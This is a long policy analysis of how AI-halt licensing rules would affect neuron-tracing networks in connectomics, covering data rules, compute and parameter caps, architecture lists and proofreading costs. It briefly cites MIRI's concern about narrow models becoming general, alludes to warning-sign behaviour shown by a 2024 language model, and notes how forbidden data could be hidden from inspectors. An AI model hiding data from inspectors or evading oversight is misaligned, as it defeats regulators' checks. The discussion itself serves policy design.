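PRISM, a method from the non-profit E11 Bio, labels each neuron with a random combination of proteins that serves as a barcode. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in mouse hippocampus. The team injected viruses carrying the genes for 18 different proteins. Each neuron took up a random selection of the viruses and filled with the corresponding proteins. The team then expanded the tissue fivefold and stained and imaged it in seven rounds to read the barcodes and five synaptic proteins.

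Eighteen proteins, each present or absent, allow 262,143 non-empty barcodes. Two neurons share a barcode more often than that number suggests, because each protein appeared in only about 20% of cells. If the proteins occur independently, two random neurons match on any one protein with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, and on all 18 with probability 0.68¹⁸, or about one in a thousand (calculated for this reference).

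The barcodes help at two stages. The software first gives neighbouring voxels with similar barcodes a high affinity, and combines this with the affinities that a network predicts from the shapes of the neurons. This made the distance traced before an error about four times longer than with a single-colour image of the same tissue. The software then joined fragments with matching barcodes, even across gaps, which brought the total improvement to eightfold. The eightfold figure applies only to neurons the viruses had labelled, and it does not show that PRISM traces neurons better than electron microscopy does.

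A rule that literally restricted training data to electron microscopy would forbid training both LICONN's and PRISM's networks, without improving safety. Images of expanded tissue contain no more text, code or human behavior than images of sliced tissue do, and the additional channels only show where certain proteins are.

### Networks first trained on photographs

Some laboratories take a network pretrained to find objects in photographs and continue training it on images of tissue. They hope that edges and textures look similar enough across images that the network will need fewer labeled examples. A popular starting point is Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM). According to *SAMCell*, its training images show everyday scenes, such as food in a supermarket and people at sporting events. *SAMCell* also found that the unmodified model often lumps densely packed cells together.

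The most useful numbers come from *FGNet* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested networks on a small block of mouse cortex. The paper's network, also called FGNet, uses SAM2, the successor to SAM, to extract coarse features. These guide a smaller network that recovers fine detail from the electron-microscope image and predicts affinities. Lower is better for both measures in the table. The Rand error reflects how often the segmentation wrongly groups or separates pairs of voxels.

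| Starting point | Network | Variation of information | Rand error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | UNETR, a transformer | 1.285 | 0.116 |
| From scratch | CAD with distillation, the best of this group | 0.884 | 0.081 |
| Electron-microscope images | UNETR with self-supervised pretraining | 0.931 | 0.243 |
| Photographs | SAM2, fine-tuned in the ordinary way | 1.355 | 0.108 |
| Photographs | FGNet, SAM2 part frozen | 0.910 | 0.096 |
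| Photographs | FGNet, fully fine-tuned | 0.797 | 0.069 |

FGNet's variation of information is 9.8% lower than that of the best network trained from scratch (calculated from the table; Li and colleagues give the gain as 12.5% in their text). On three blocks of fly brain and another block of mouse brain, the gain was between 0.7% and 4.6%. These are modest improvements, and the main test block was only a few micrometres across. Sheridan and colleagues found that rankings can be unreliable even on much larger regions.

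It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the photographs. Removing SAM2 raised FGNet's variation of information to 1.108, but it took out a large part of the network as well as the pretraining. A fairer test would train the same network from random weights, but Li and colleagues do not report one. Ordinary fine-tuning of SAM2 did worse than most of the networks trained from scratch, so FGNet's specialised design clearly matters a lot.

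Pretraining on electron-microscope images, which the data rule would allow, may provide much of the same benefit. UNETR's variation of information fell by 28% with this pretraining, although its Rand error doubled. The two UNETR results also come from different research groups, so differences in training could explain part of the change.

Other evidence for pretraining on photographs is mixed. *NeuroSeg Meets DINOv3* (2026) reports faster training and a lower training loss for 3D neuron segmentation when the network starts from photograph-trained weights, but a lower training loss doesn't guarantee better results on new tissue. In Khateri and colleagues' test on fly cell bodies, the version that started from DINOv2 scored 0.740 on a measure of how well it separated individual cells (1 is perfect), while a version built on another network, SwinIR, scored 0.818. They do not state SwinIR's starting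 weights, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining on photographs either.

Networks trained on photographs can also carry unsuitable biases into microscopy. Many take red, green and blue channels as input, so laboratories give them three neighbouring greyscale slices instead. Molnár (2025), in *Mitigating Pretraining-Induced Attention Asymmetry in 2D+ Electron Microscopy Image Segmentation*, found that such networks weight the slices unequally for no good reason. Resetting the first weights so that all channels start out equal largely fixed this without reducing accuracy. *Segment Anything for Microscopy* found that SAM's design could not support one model that improved consistently on both light and electron microscopy. The team trained separate models, and the one for electron microscopy covers mitochondria and nuclei, not whole neurons.

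On this evidence, excluding photographs would reduce accuracy only slightly. The safety benefit is also small for weights that are already public, like SAM2's, because anyone can download them. The stronger reason to exclude photographs is that an inspector can't easily establish what a network has learned from a vast collection of them. A regulator could still permit named vision models from before the halt if a laboratory showed that they saved a lot of proofreading.

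### Wording for a licence

The following definition would allow LICONN, PRISM and MoGen while excluding photographs and text:

> Permitted training data are:
>
> 1. images of preserved biological tissue taken with any kind of microscope, including stained, expanded or genetically labelled tissue;
> 2. labels for these images, if people drew or checked them, an instrument measured them, or a model trained only on permitted data predicted them;
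> 3. shapes of cells and their parts taken from reconstructions made from these images, and records of which pieces belong together;
> 4. synthetic images, labels and shapes, if every trained model used to make them learned only from permitted data.
>
> Permitted data do not include computer code, written language other than a fixed list of label names, or recordings of brain activity or of human or animal behaviour. A network that starts from another network's weights counts as trained on that network's data too.

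The word "preserved" excludes recordings of living brains, which light microscopes can also make. The MICrONS project, for example, recorded neural activity in a mouse before slicing its brain. A network trained on such recordings might learn to imitate how a brain responds to the world, which is much closer to what a halt is meant to prevent than tracing membranes is. The final sentence stops developers from pretraining a network on any data they like and then submitting only its last training set for approval.

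### What the data rule achieves

A network can't learn to write, program or persuade people from data that contain no examples of these things. The data rule is therefore a useful safeguard even if the laboratory misjudges what the network will be able to do.

The rule is also fairly easy to check when the dataset is small. The 33 labelled blocks that trained the original flood-filling network contain 4,862 slices. At one slice per second, an inspector could look at all of them in about 80 minutes (calculated for this reference), whereas nobody could read a large language model's training data in a lifetime. The inspector would immediately notice a photograph or a page of text among the slices.

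Self-supervised learning makes the training data harder to inspect because it can use whole unlabelled volumes. The 2 petabytes of MICrONS images would take about 60 years to view at one tile of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels per second, so the inspector would have to sample. If 1% of the tiles contained something forbidden, 300 random tiles would include at least one of them 95% of the time. But 1% of 2 petabytes is 20 terabytes, enough for about 3 trillion words, and a cheat could hide much less than that with a lower chance of being caught. (These are also calculations for this reference.) The inspector would not see data disguised as image noise.

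Published datasets avoid this problem. Liu and colleagues list the origin of each volume in MitoEM 2.0 and provide checksums, which are short codes computed from the files that change if the files are altered. An inspector can use these to confirm that a laboratory's copy matches the published one, and check images by eye only when the data are unpublished. To check labels, an inspector could have a second person relabel a sample and investigate if the results differed widely. When a second person independently relabelled eight of the 28 volumes in MitoEM 2.0, the two sets of labels agreed closely, with an average F1 score of 93%.

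The data rule doesn't limit the size of a model. A network with a trillion parameters would comply if it were trained only on images of tissue, and its owner could later train it on something else. The rule also doesn't restrict methods. EMmamba, one of the networks in Li and colleagues' comparison, comes from research on scaling up autoregressive pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next piece of its input, as language models do. EMmamba was trained on electron-microscope images, but an advance in autoregressive pretraining could be just as useful to someone building a chatbot.

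## Restricting size, architecture and output

Limits on a network's size, design and output matter most if a model trained for one task can become general just by getting very good at it. MIRI thinks this would happen to a model trained for medicine. For a model that traces neurons, it depends on how much of the proofreader's job the model takes over.

### Can a narrow model turn general?

MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*, from September 2025, is a thought experiment about an international project that uses AI for medical research. MIRI advises against trying this. If someone had to, it suggests having a weak AI first read medical papers and rewrite the facts in a special-purpose language. The project would then train a second AI on those facts alone, so that it learned nothing about programming, human psychology or the existence of a wider world. The researchers would stop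 at the first warning sign of the kind that Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 language model, already showed.

MIRI expects this to let a medical AI improve further before becoming dangerous, but not indefinitely. "The facts in medicine are shadows cast by a larger world," MIRI writes, and some medical problems benefit from general intelligence. An AI that kept improving at medicine would eventually have to reason about that world. MIRI treats each new ability as a safety burden, and expects programming, AI research, game theory and the prediction of individual people to make an AI dangerous sooner than medicine would.

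The argument depends on a task that keeps rewarding deeper understanding, as medicine does well beyond present ability. Labelling voxels in a small window soon stops rewarding it. *U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015) lists scores from a public contest in outlining neurons, where the paper's network had a Rand error of 0.0382, against 0.0021 for people. Once a network matches the labels about as well as a second person would, it can learn almost nothing more from them.

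The images do contain other information, such as how the stain spread and how the knife cut, and the labels reflect the habits of the people who drew them. For example, a network might score slightly better by learning that its annotators draw boundaries too thick, but it can correct for this statistically without modeling how people think.

A flood-filling network is a slightly harder case than an affinity network because it takes its own earlier output as input. It can run thousands of steps on one neuron, so its 17 layers don't limit the total amount of computation. In principle, this loop can do much more than a single pass. But MIRI's argument is still very weak here, because training rewards only a correct mask, and the network has half a million weights and no memory except that mask.

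The concern about what a network learns is somewhat stronger when its field of view is wider. A network whose input covers whole neurons can learn which cell types exist and how they usually connect, which is knowledge about brains as well as images. This still seems a minor concern by MIRI's standards, since it involves no programming or human behaviour. A model trained to predict what circuits compute would be more worrying.

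#### Models that proofread

The clearest case is an agent that does the proofreader's whole job. *ConnectomeBench* (2025) tested language models on parts of that job and found them good at correcting splits but weak on merges. The paper anticipates that such models will eventually replace human effort.

*Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that take both images and text. Each model was given microscope images with one or two segments tinted and answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether the red and blue segments belong to the same neuron. Before fine-tuning, the openly available models scored at or near chance. The team then trained small add-ons to these models on mouse and fly examples while leaving the original weights unchanged, a method called LoRA. For comparison, they fine-tuned ordinary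 image networks on the same task.

The table gives balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%.

| Test | Best adapted vision-language model | Best specialist network |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, splits | 93.3% | 94.9% |
| Mouse, merges | 84.6% | 86.1% |
| Fly, splits | 86.6% | 90.1% |
| Fly, merges | 80.1% | 79.7% |
| Human, splits (species not in training) | 83.1% | 85.4% |
| Human, merges (species not in training) | 77.3% | 66.9% |
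| Zebrafish, splits (species not in training) | 88.0% | 89.3% |
| Zebrafish, merges (species not in training) | 82.7% | 74.7% |

The general models did better only on merges, and mainly in unfamiliar species. The team suggests that pretraining on images and text supplied context that the small networks lacked. This is weak evidence for MIRI's view, because broad knowledge seems to help with the harder judgements. But the general models were also far larger, so broad knowledge may not be the reason they did better. The full test set contains only 60 merge sites from human tissue and 54 from zebrafish. If the transfer test used those sites, the general models led by about six sites in human tissue and four in zebrafish.

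The models in the experiment could already converse before they were given any data on neurons, so the experiment also doesn't show a narrow model becoming general. A laboratory that wants a proofreading agent will probably start from a general model, and a licence should treat that separately from training a segmentation network.

### Six possible limits

#### Parameters

A parameter cap limits how much a network can store and makes the network a poor starting point for a language model. It is also the easiest limit to check, because an inspector can count the numbers in the weights file.

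The cap would cost little at present. Jiang and colleagues list the size of each network they tested on a block of fly brain, along with the operations it needs to process a block of image:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) | Rand error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroMamba | 2.1 | 221 | 0.137 |
| PEA | 2.1 | 177 | 0.175 |
| Superhuman | 1.6 | 186 | 0.176 |
| MALA | 84.0 | 414 | 0.179 |
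| U-Mamba | 3.5 | 620 | 0.201 |
| SegMamba | 64.2 | 1,214 | 0.201 |
| Local shape descriptors | 1.6 | 186 | 0.217 |
| SwinUNETR | 62.0 | 440 | 0.224 |
| EMmamba | 26.8 | 323 | 0.277 |
| UNETR | 115.2 | 752 | 0.314 |

A cap of 10 million parameters would have excluded five of the ten networks but none of the best three. It would also narrowly exclude MoGen, the generator of synthetic neuron shapes, which has 10.7 million. A cap of 1 billion is too loose to keep out language models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an example of one with only 600 million parameters. A cap of about 100 million seems sensible, as it is nearly fifty times the size of NeuroMamba and well below the size of that language model.

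A model's parameter count is a poor guide to how much computation it performs. U-Mamba has one twenty-fourth as many parameters as MALA but performs 1.5 times as many operations. A laboratory could also divide a large model into several small ones that pass information to each other, so a cap on model size should apply to their combined size.

#### Training compute

A cap on training FLOP limits the size of the network and the amount of training together, which is why the European Commission prefers a compute threshold over separate limits on parameters and data. Its guidelines allow either method used earlier (multiplying chip time by speed and utilisation, or counting operations directly) if the result is accurate to within 30%.

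NeuroMamba shows why a licence should require records of running time and utilisation. The model was trained for 200,000 steps, with two image blocks per step. If the operation counts in the table refer to the same standard block that Jiang and colleagues used for timing, training took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The earlier estimate of 3 × 10²⁰, which assumed a month at the chip's peak speed, is about 1,500 times higher. Both figures were calculated for this reference. An applicant who keeps these records can avoid a discrepancy of this size.

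A licence also has to define which operations count. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, and seems to leave out trial networks that a laboratory discards. The MIRI draft agreement converts operations to 16-bit equivalents and appears to count a whole hyperparameter search as one run. A search over thirty networks that each need the same amount of computation could therefore count thirty times as much under the draft as under the Commission's guidelines.

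A cap of 10²² FLOP would not restrict current segmentation networks, but it can miss a general model with a small add-on. If a laboratory adapts a model with 12 billion parameters on the 531,734 training examples that Li and colleagues used, and each example takes 1,000 tokens (the pieces of input the model processes), one pass through the examples takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (calculated for this reference). That is far below the cap, even though the model can write essays. The total counted against the cap should therefore include the computing used to produce any starting weights. The Commission already requires this when it assesses whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

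#### Field of view

A limit on the field of view would prevent a network from combining information across long distances. An inspector can read the window size from the code, or change a distant voxel and see whether the output changes. The second test matters for flood-filling networks because their mask can carry information well beyond the current window.

Affinity networks would probably still work under a limit of a few micrometres. Jiang and colleagues tried NeuroMamba with three block shapes, none longer than about 2.6 micrometres on any side, and its Rand error stayed between 0.133 and 0.137. But PATHFINDER's shape model uses points up to 10 micrometres from a central point, and checking whether an object has two cell bodies can require a much wider view. The limit would therefore exclude some of the most useful tools for finding errors.

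The limit also gives little protection. A flood-filling window covers only a tiny piece of brain, but at one byte per voxel its 18,513 voxels could hold about 3,000 English words (calculated for this reference), enough for a long conversation. A licence could reasonably leave this limit out.

#### Outputs

Restricting outputs to voxel labels and join scores would stop a laboratory from licensing a network that writes text, issues commands or generates pictures. An inspector would check this by looking at the network's last layer and the targets it learned to match.

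A rule that specifies only the last layer is not enough, because an affinity network outputs three numbers per voxel and a colour-image generator outputs three numbers per pixel, which is nearly the same format. The affinity network's numbers are affinities because it was trained to match affinities, so the rule also has to specify the training targets.

A strict version of the rule would exclude a lot of ordinary connectomics. It would rule out local shape descriptors and the displacements that align neighbouring images, since these are neither labels nor join scores. It would also exclude MoGen and the method in *Diffusion Model-Based Data Augmentation for Enhanced Neuron Segmentation* (2026), which makes extra training data with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators.

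The restrictions would also hinder compression. *Towards 1000-fold Electron Microscopy Image Compression for Connectomics* (2025) combines a network that turns image patches into entries from a learned codebook with a transformer that models how the entries fit together, similar to how a language model predicts words. A thousandfold reduction would shrink an exabyte of mouse-brain images to a petabyte.

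A better rule would allow any measurement of the tissue or its reconstruction, including shape descriptors and alignment. Image and shape generators could have their own licence category, in which the data rule keeps them from learning to produce anything except tissue.

#### Text input

A ban on text input would stop people from giving a network instructions in words, and would rule out newly trained vision-language proofreaders. The ban is easy to check, because a network that accepts text needs some way of turning characters or words into numbers. The licence should still allow a short list of settings, such as the species and the voxel size.

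Where labelled examples exist, the ban would reduce accuracy only slightly. On the full set of proofreading sites, Li and colleagues' best adapted model scored 95.0% on splits and 90.9% on merges, compared with 94.2% and 91.1% for a much smaller image network. The loss could be larger for new species, as in the table above. Some automated help would also remain available. *Probe-EM* (2026) reports a 33.4% cut in manual proofreading time using a verification step built on a segmentation network called NeuroSAM 2. A ban on text would probably not affect this method.

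Using an existing vision-language model without further training is a poor substitute. Even with four worked examples in the prompt, the best model in that study reached only 76.4% on mouse splits. A regulator could therefore allow LoRA add-ons for named pre-halt models if the add-ons are trained only to answer yes or no about a piece of tissue. Because the general model already exists, such an add-on gives its owner hardly any new general ability.

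#### Approved architectures

An architecture list is the only one of the six limits aimed at research methods. The technique whitelist in the MIRI draft is partly a way to detect forbidden research, because Scher and colleagues would treat a novel method in a monitored training run as evidence of it. An inspector would compare the laboratory's code with the list, which takes more judgement than counting parameters. The work excluded depends on whether the list contains complete networks or their components, and the history of segmentation helps to decide between the two.

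### How the EU and the US have defined generality

Two governments have already decided which models count as general or potentially dangerous, though neither was drafting rules for a halt. The European Commission's guidelines explain who counts as a provider of a general-purpose model and so has duties under the EU's AI Act. US Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) set out which models companies had to report to the government. President Trump has since rescinded it.

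| Rule | Computing threshold | Other condition | A flood-filling network |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, 2025 | More than 10²³ FLOP | Can generate language, or make images or video from text | Outside: at most about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and it outputs a mask |
| US order, general threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | None | Outside by a factor of about 600,000 |
| US order, lower threshold | More than 10²³ operations | Trained on "primarily biological sequence data" | Outside by a factor of about 600, and it uses images |

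The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It considers text-to-image and text-to-video models less versatile, but still flexible enough to include. The consultation draft set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, according to a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission raised it because the models below 10²³ in its examples came from non-commercial research groups.

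The EU criterion is only a first indication. A model that meets it is still not general-purpose if it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission's examples include models for transcribing speech, sharpening images and filling in damaged parts of images, each trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. A model that misses the criterion still counts as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks. A flood-filling network only traces neurons, so it is not general-purpose on this test either. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they set out how the Commission will apply the law (European Commission, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

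The US order set a lower compute threshold based on a model's training data instead of its output. That threshold applied to "biological sequence data", meaning strings such as DNA or protein letters, so models trained on electron-microscope images would have fallen under the general threshold. A similar rule that shortened the phrase to "biological data" would make the threshold for connectomics a thousand times lower. Today's networks would still be far below it, but the thousandfold larger flood-filling network considered earlier, at up to 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, could exceed it.

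The order also covered computing clusters with fast internal links and a theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second. That is the capacity of about 100,000 H100s, roughly thirty times as many as it would take to segment a mouse brain in two years with flood-filling (calculated for this reference).

#### Narrow does not mean harmless

The EU test has a gap that a halt should not copy. In *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, Hopkins (2025) discusses ESM3-large, a protein model trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP. It exceeds the computing threshold, but the guidelines appear to leave it out because it generates protein sequences instead of human language. Hopkins fears that such models could help people design deadlier pathogens. She argues that the EU could close the gap by counting protein sequences as a language or by deciding that the model is general within biology.

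The evidence for that danger is disputed. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, concluded from the available studies that current language models and biological tools pose no immediate risk. Still, the example shows that a rule about language output tests for only one kind of danger. A neuron segmenter passes because tracing cells is harmless in itself, and a reviewer has to establish that separately.

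The EU's exemption for narrow models also has no upper limit on computing. If MIRI is right that training on a narrow task can eventually make a model general, a halt needs such a limit even for models that only process images of tissue. The EU's output test would work well as a quick screen for small networks, but it shouldn't replace the computing threshold for large ones.

### Does segmentation research advance general AI?

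Convolutional networks were developed outside connectomics, and researchers were already using them to read handwritten postcodes in 1989. In 2007, a team that included Viren Jain and Sebastian Seung applied them to electron-microscope images of brain tissue. According to Januszewski and colleagues, the original flood-filling network had an architecture almost identical to that of the 2007 network, apart from additions such as the mask.

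A public contest in 2012 asked entrants to mark neuron membranes in images of a fruit fly larva's nerve cord. Dan Cireşan and colleagues won by a large margin with a deep convolutional network that classified each pixel separately, using the patch of image around it. This was slow because neighbouring patches overlap, so the network repeated most of its work. The win was an early success for deep networks, though Ronneberger and colleagues credit the field's breakthrough to a different network, which Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues trained on a million photographs.

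Ronneberger's team then built the U-Net to do better on the same neuron images. It processes a large image in one pass and needs very few labels. The team had 30 training images of 512 × 512 pixels, which they randomly stretched to create more variety. They also gave extra weight to the thin gaps between touching cells. The U-Net's Rand error was 24% lower than the 2012 winner's best (0.0382 against 0.0504), and it segmented an image in less than a second. The team predicted that others could easily apply the design to many more tasks.

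A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little at each step. Its network takes in a noisy image and returns an estimate of the noise that is the same size as the image. A U-Net suits this task because it also turns an image into an equally large map. *Efficient Diffusion Models* (2024) traces the use of U-Nets as the core of diffusion models to a model called DDPM. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its successor SDXL still used modified U-Nets, according to *oboro* (2025).

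This is a real case of a method for tracing neurons spreading into general AI. The network would have passed every test discussed so far except an architecture list. It trained for ten hours on one Nvidia Titan chip, which is at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or one sixty-thousandth of the threshold at which the MIRI draft requires approval. It had about 31 million parameters, was trained on microscope images, took no text as input and output cell labels. The FLOP and parameter figures were calculated for this reference.

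#### How much difference the U-Net made

Image generators probably didn't depend on the U-Net for long. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) replaced it with a transformer and outperformed the earlier U-Net-based models it was compared with. The paper concluded that the U-Net's built-in assumptions about images are "not crucial". *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) describes transformers as having replaced U-Nets in advanced diffusion models.

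The U-Net did have advantages at first. *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) compared U-Nets and transformers under controlled conditions and found transformers harder to train from scratch, because they lack the U-Net's built-in assumptions. It also found that a U-Net 45% smaller than SDXL's performed about as well. Without the U-Net, good image generators might have arrived somewhat later or cost more to train.

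Other people might also have invented something similar. The U-Net modified an existing design, the fully convolutional network, and Januszewski and colleagues note that SharpMask, a system for outlining objects, has a similar overall architecture. SharpMask came a little later, so it may have owed something to the U-Net. I estimate from this record that the U-Net brought image generation forward by between a few months and two years, but nobody can measure this. The effect on language models, which use transformers, was probably much smaller.

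#### Methods that connectomics borrowed

Most of the borrowing in the methods described here is by connectomics from general AI. Flood-filling networks use residual units, shortcuts between layers that Kaiming He and colleagues developed for recognising objects in photographs. MoGen uses flow matching, a technique from general generative AI. Jiang and colleagues chose Mamba partly because a version with 3 billion parameters had outperformed transformers of the same size on language. Diffusion models, which once relied on a network built for neurons, now generate training images for neuron segmentation.

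These examples suggest that segmentation researchers mostly adapt ideas from larger fields, though the examples are not a systematic count, and a borrowed method can return to its original field in an improved form. This pattern is to be expected, because far fewer people work on neuron tracing than on language and photographs. A halt that stopped general AI research would cut off much of the supply of new ideas for connectomics, even if it allowed segmentation research to continue.

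### What an architecture list would have stopped

If regulators had frozen a list of permitted complete architectures at the end of 2014, it would have blocked the U-Net, including its later use in image generators. It would also have blocked flood-filling networks, which made fewer than half as many errors as the best rival in their first test. Laboratories would have had to trace neurons with older convolutional networks, many of which repeated almost the same computation for neighboring pixels. Much of the progress behind the fly and mouse maps came from designs the list would have excluded.

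A list of permitted parts, by contrast, would have allowed the U-Net, because its convolutions, steps that shrink or enlarge the image, and connections that copy detail across all existed before 2015. It would also have allowed the first flood-filling network if regulators accepted a feedback loop as an existing technique and had added residual units by then. The list would have avoided most of the harm to connectomics, but it would not have prevented the one clear case of spillover.

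A list of permitted parts strict enough to stop the next U-Net would also stop most improvements in segmentation, because both are usually new arrangements of familiar parts. There doesn't seem to be a good way around this. For training runs below 10²² FLOP, the likely benefit is too small to justify losing those improvements. Above that threshold, where laboratories need approval anyway, a list is reasonable. From the start, it should include convolutions, residual units, attention, Mamba layers and the feedback loop of flood-filling networks, and laboratories should be free to combine them. A new part that would work equally well on text should need its own review.

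## How much each restriction would slow reconstruction

A halt would slow brain mapping mainly by leaving more errors for people to correct. On a mouse brain, a ban on all retraining could add thousands or tens of thousands of person-years of proofreading. A rule that still allowed new small networks trained on microscope images would add none compared with today's methods. (Except where a source is named, the sums in this section are calculations for this reference. They count a person-year as 2,000 hours, or 50 weeks.)

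### What proofreading costs now

Proofreading the female fly brain took about 33 person-years. Li and colleagues put the number of edits at about three million, which is roughly 80 seconds per edit. Berg and colleagues estimate that the slightly larger male nervous system took 44 person-years, with 29 expert proofreaders working over three years. These totals depend on when a team decides to stop, since even the male fly map still has millions of unattached fragments.

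Mouse neurons take much longer to proofread. By September 2024, the MICrONS Consortium had recorded 1,046,656 edits and proofread the axons of 1,433 neurons. Payne and colleagues describe this as over a million manual fixes for about 1,500 neurons, or around 700 each. That slightly overstates the work per neuron, because software made more than 164,000 of the edits and many others separated cells or tidied dendrites elsewhere in the volume. The Consortium gives a range of 100 to 1,000 edits per axon. A full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 axon extensions a week, so one axon takes between a day and two and a half weeks.

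For a whole mouse brain, Payne adapts these estimates from a Wellcome report:

| Step | Cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million | 5 years |
| Alignment and segmentation | $800 million | 2 years |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | 7–15 years |

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) puts proofreading at more than 95% of the total cost, as Payne does. The table supports that share only at the top of the range. At $7 billion, the share is 86%. Payne also gives a proofreading cost of $2 billion a year, or $14–30 billion over 7 to 15 years, so the dollar figures are probably accurate only to within a factor of two or three. Proofreading is by far the largest cost under any of these estimates.

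### Person-years for a mouse brain

Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics*, published in 2023, estimates that proofreading a mouse brain might take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. A more recent figure from Google implies a higher number. MoGen's synthetic neuron shapes reduced PATHFINDER's errors by 4.4%, and Januszewski and Rieger equate this with 157 person-years saved on a mouse brain. If labour is proportional to errors, the work that PATHFINDER leaves is

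157 ÷ 0.044 ≈ 3,600 person-years

PATHFINDER's developers say it lets people proofread up to 84 times as fast as earlier estimates assumed. Without it, proofreading could take up to 84 times as long, or about 300,000 person-years.

Two other projects give a rough check on the figures for older methods. Zanichelli and colleagues report that experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected in H01, the human cortex dataset. The low end of the MICrONS range is about one working day per axon. The table applies both rates to the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain, a count taken from Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*.

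| Basis | Person-years without PATHFINDER | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome | 100,000 | A round number for the technology of 2023 |
| H01, 3.5 hours per neuron | 120,000 | The tissue was a thin slab, so most long axons were cut short |
| MICrONS, 100 edits per axon | 280,000 | Uses the low end of the range, and only for cortex |
| Google's saving, multiplied by 84 | 300,000 | Uses the highest speed-up claimed |

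The dollar figures don't show whether 100,000 or 300,000 person-years is the better estimate. A total of $7–21 billion works out to $70,000–210,000 per person-year at the lower estimate and $23,000–70,000 at the higher one, and both ranges are believable, depending on where the proofreaders live. Wellcome's labour and dollar estimates also come from the same report, so their agreement isn't an independent check. If Wellcome's 100,000 is correct and 3,600 person-years remain, PATHFINDER's real gain is about 28-fold. For the older methods, 100,000 to 300,000 person-years is a reasonable range.

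The estimate of 3,600 person-years is less reliable. PATHFINDER makes about 0.79 errors per millimetre of axon. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres, at 4 kilometres of axon per cubic millimetre, has about 2 billion millimetres of axon, so PATHFINDER would make about 1.6 billion errors. Correcting them all in 3,600 person-years would allow 16 seconds for each. At 80 seconds per edit, the rate in the female fly project, the work would take about 18,000 person-years. At the MICrONS rate of 500 edits per person per week, it would take about 64,000.

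The real figure could be lower. Some errors affect only twigs that are not worth fixing, one edit can repair several errors, and the rest of the brain may hold less axon than cortex does. Dividing Wellcome's estimate by ten, to account for PATHFINDER's tenfold reduction in errors, gives 10,000. The comparisons below use a low figure of 3,600 and a high figure of 18,000, though the true number could be higher still.

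### Frozen models on unfamiliar tissue

A strict frozen-only rule would forbid even the small fine-tuning runs that the MIRI draft agreement leaves unrestricted.

In *Multiplexed volumetric CLEM enabled by antibody derivatives provides new insights*, Han, Lu and colleagues (2023) segmented a piece of mouse cerebellum measuring 164 × 200 × 26 micrometres with a flood-filling network trained on H01. Both the species and the brain region were new to the network, but the team gave it no new ground truth. Instead, they adjusted the images to suit the network by evening out the contrast and lowering the resolution from 4 nanometres per pixel to the 16 or 32 that it took as input. People then joined the resulting fragments into cells by hand.

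This worked well enough for the team to reconstruct the cells they wanted, including Purkinje cells (the large output neurons of the cerebellum) and several types of smaller neuron. It doesn't show that a frozen network could support a full connectome. Han and colleagues give no error rate, and they reconstructed only selected cells in a volume of less than a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At 32-nanometre resolution, a thin axon may also be only two or three voxels wide.

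A second method used a U-Net to mark membranes at a finer resolution of 8 nanometres. It needed three rounds of retraining, in which a person corrected the network's output and the network learned from the corrections. A rule allowing only frozen models would have prohibited this retraining.

Numbers for the loss of accuracy are scarce. The best ones come from networks that judge possible errors, so they are only a rough guide to the loss for networks that segment. Li and colleagues trained a small image network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, on mouse and fly examples and tested it on human and zebrafish tissue. The table gives the share of wrong judgements, which is 100% minus the balanced accuracy.

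| Task | Mouse | Fly | Human (new) | Zebrafish (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split errors | 5.1% | 9.9% | 14.6% | 10.7% |
| Merge errors | 14.1% | 20.3% | 33.1% | 25.3% |

The network was wrong 1.8 to 2.9 times as often on the new species as on mouse, and 1.1 to 1.6 times as often as on fly. A fair guess is therefore that a frozen network would make about twice as many errors on unfamiliar tissue, though unusual staining or damaged sections could raise the error rate much more.

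Laboratories could reduce the delay by preparing before a halt begins. A mouse project could label samples from many brain regions, train on all of them and archive the weights and labels, much as Mohinta and colleagues published theirs with Catena. This would not help with a species or staining method that the samples did not include.

### Software that makes the corrections

Both better segmentation and automating the proofreader's decisions can save labour. A halt would restrict some of the tools for automating those decisions more than others.

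#### Autoproof

*Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) reuses the record of proofreaders' decisions, which most projects discard. During the male fly project, proofreaders decided whether to join pairs of fragments for which the segmentation software's output was uncertain. Huang, Katz and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 40,000 of these decisions and tested it on 20,000 others.

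The network receives a cube of tissue about one micrometre wide, with a mask for each of the two fragments, and outputs a score for joining them. Adding information about the fragments' wider shape and their synaptic partners improved the results slightly.

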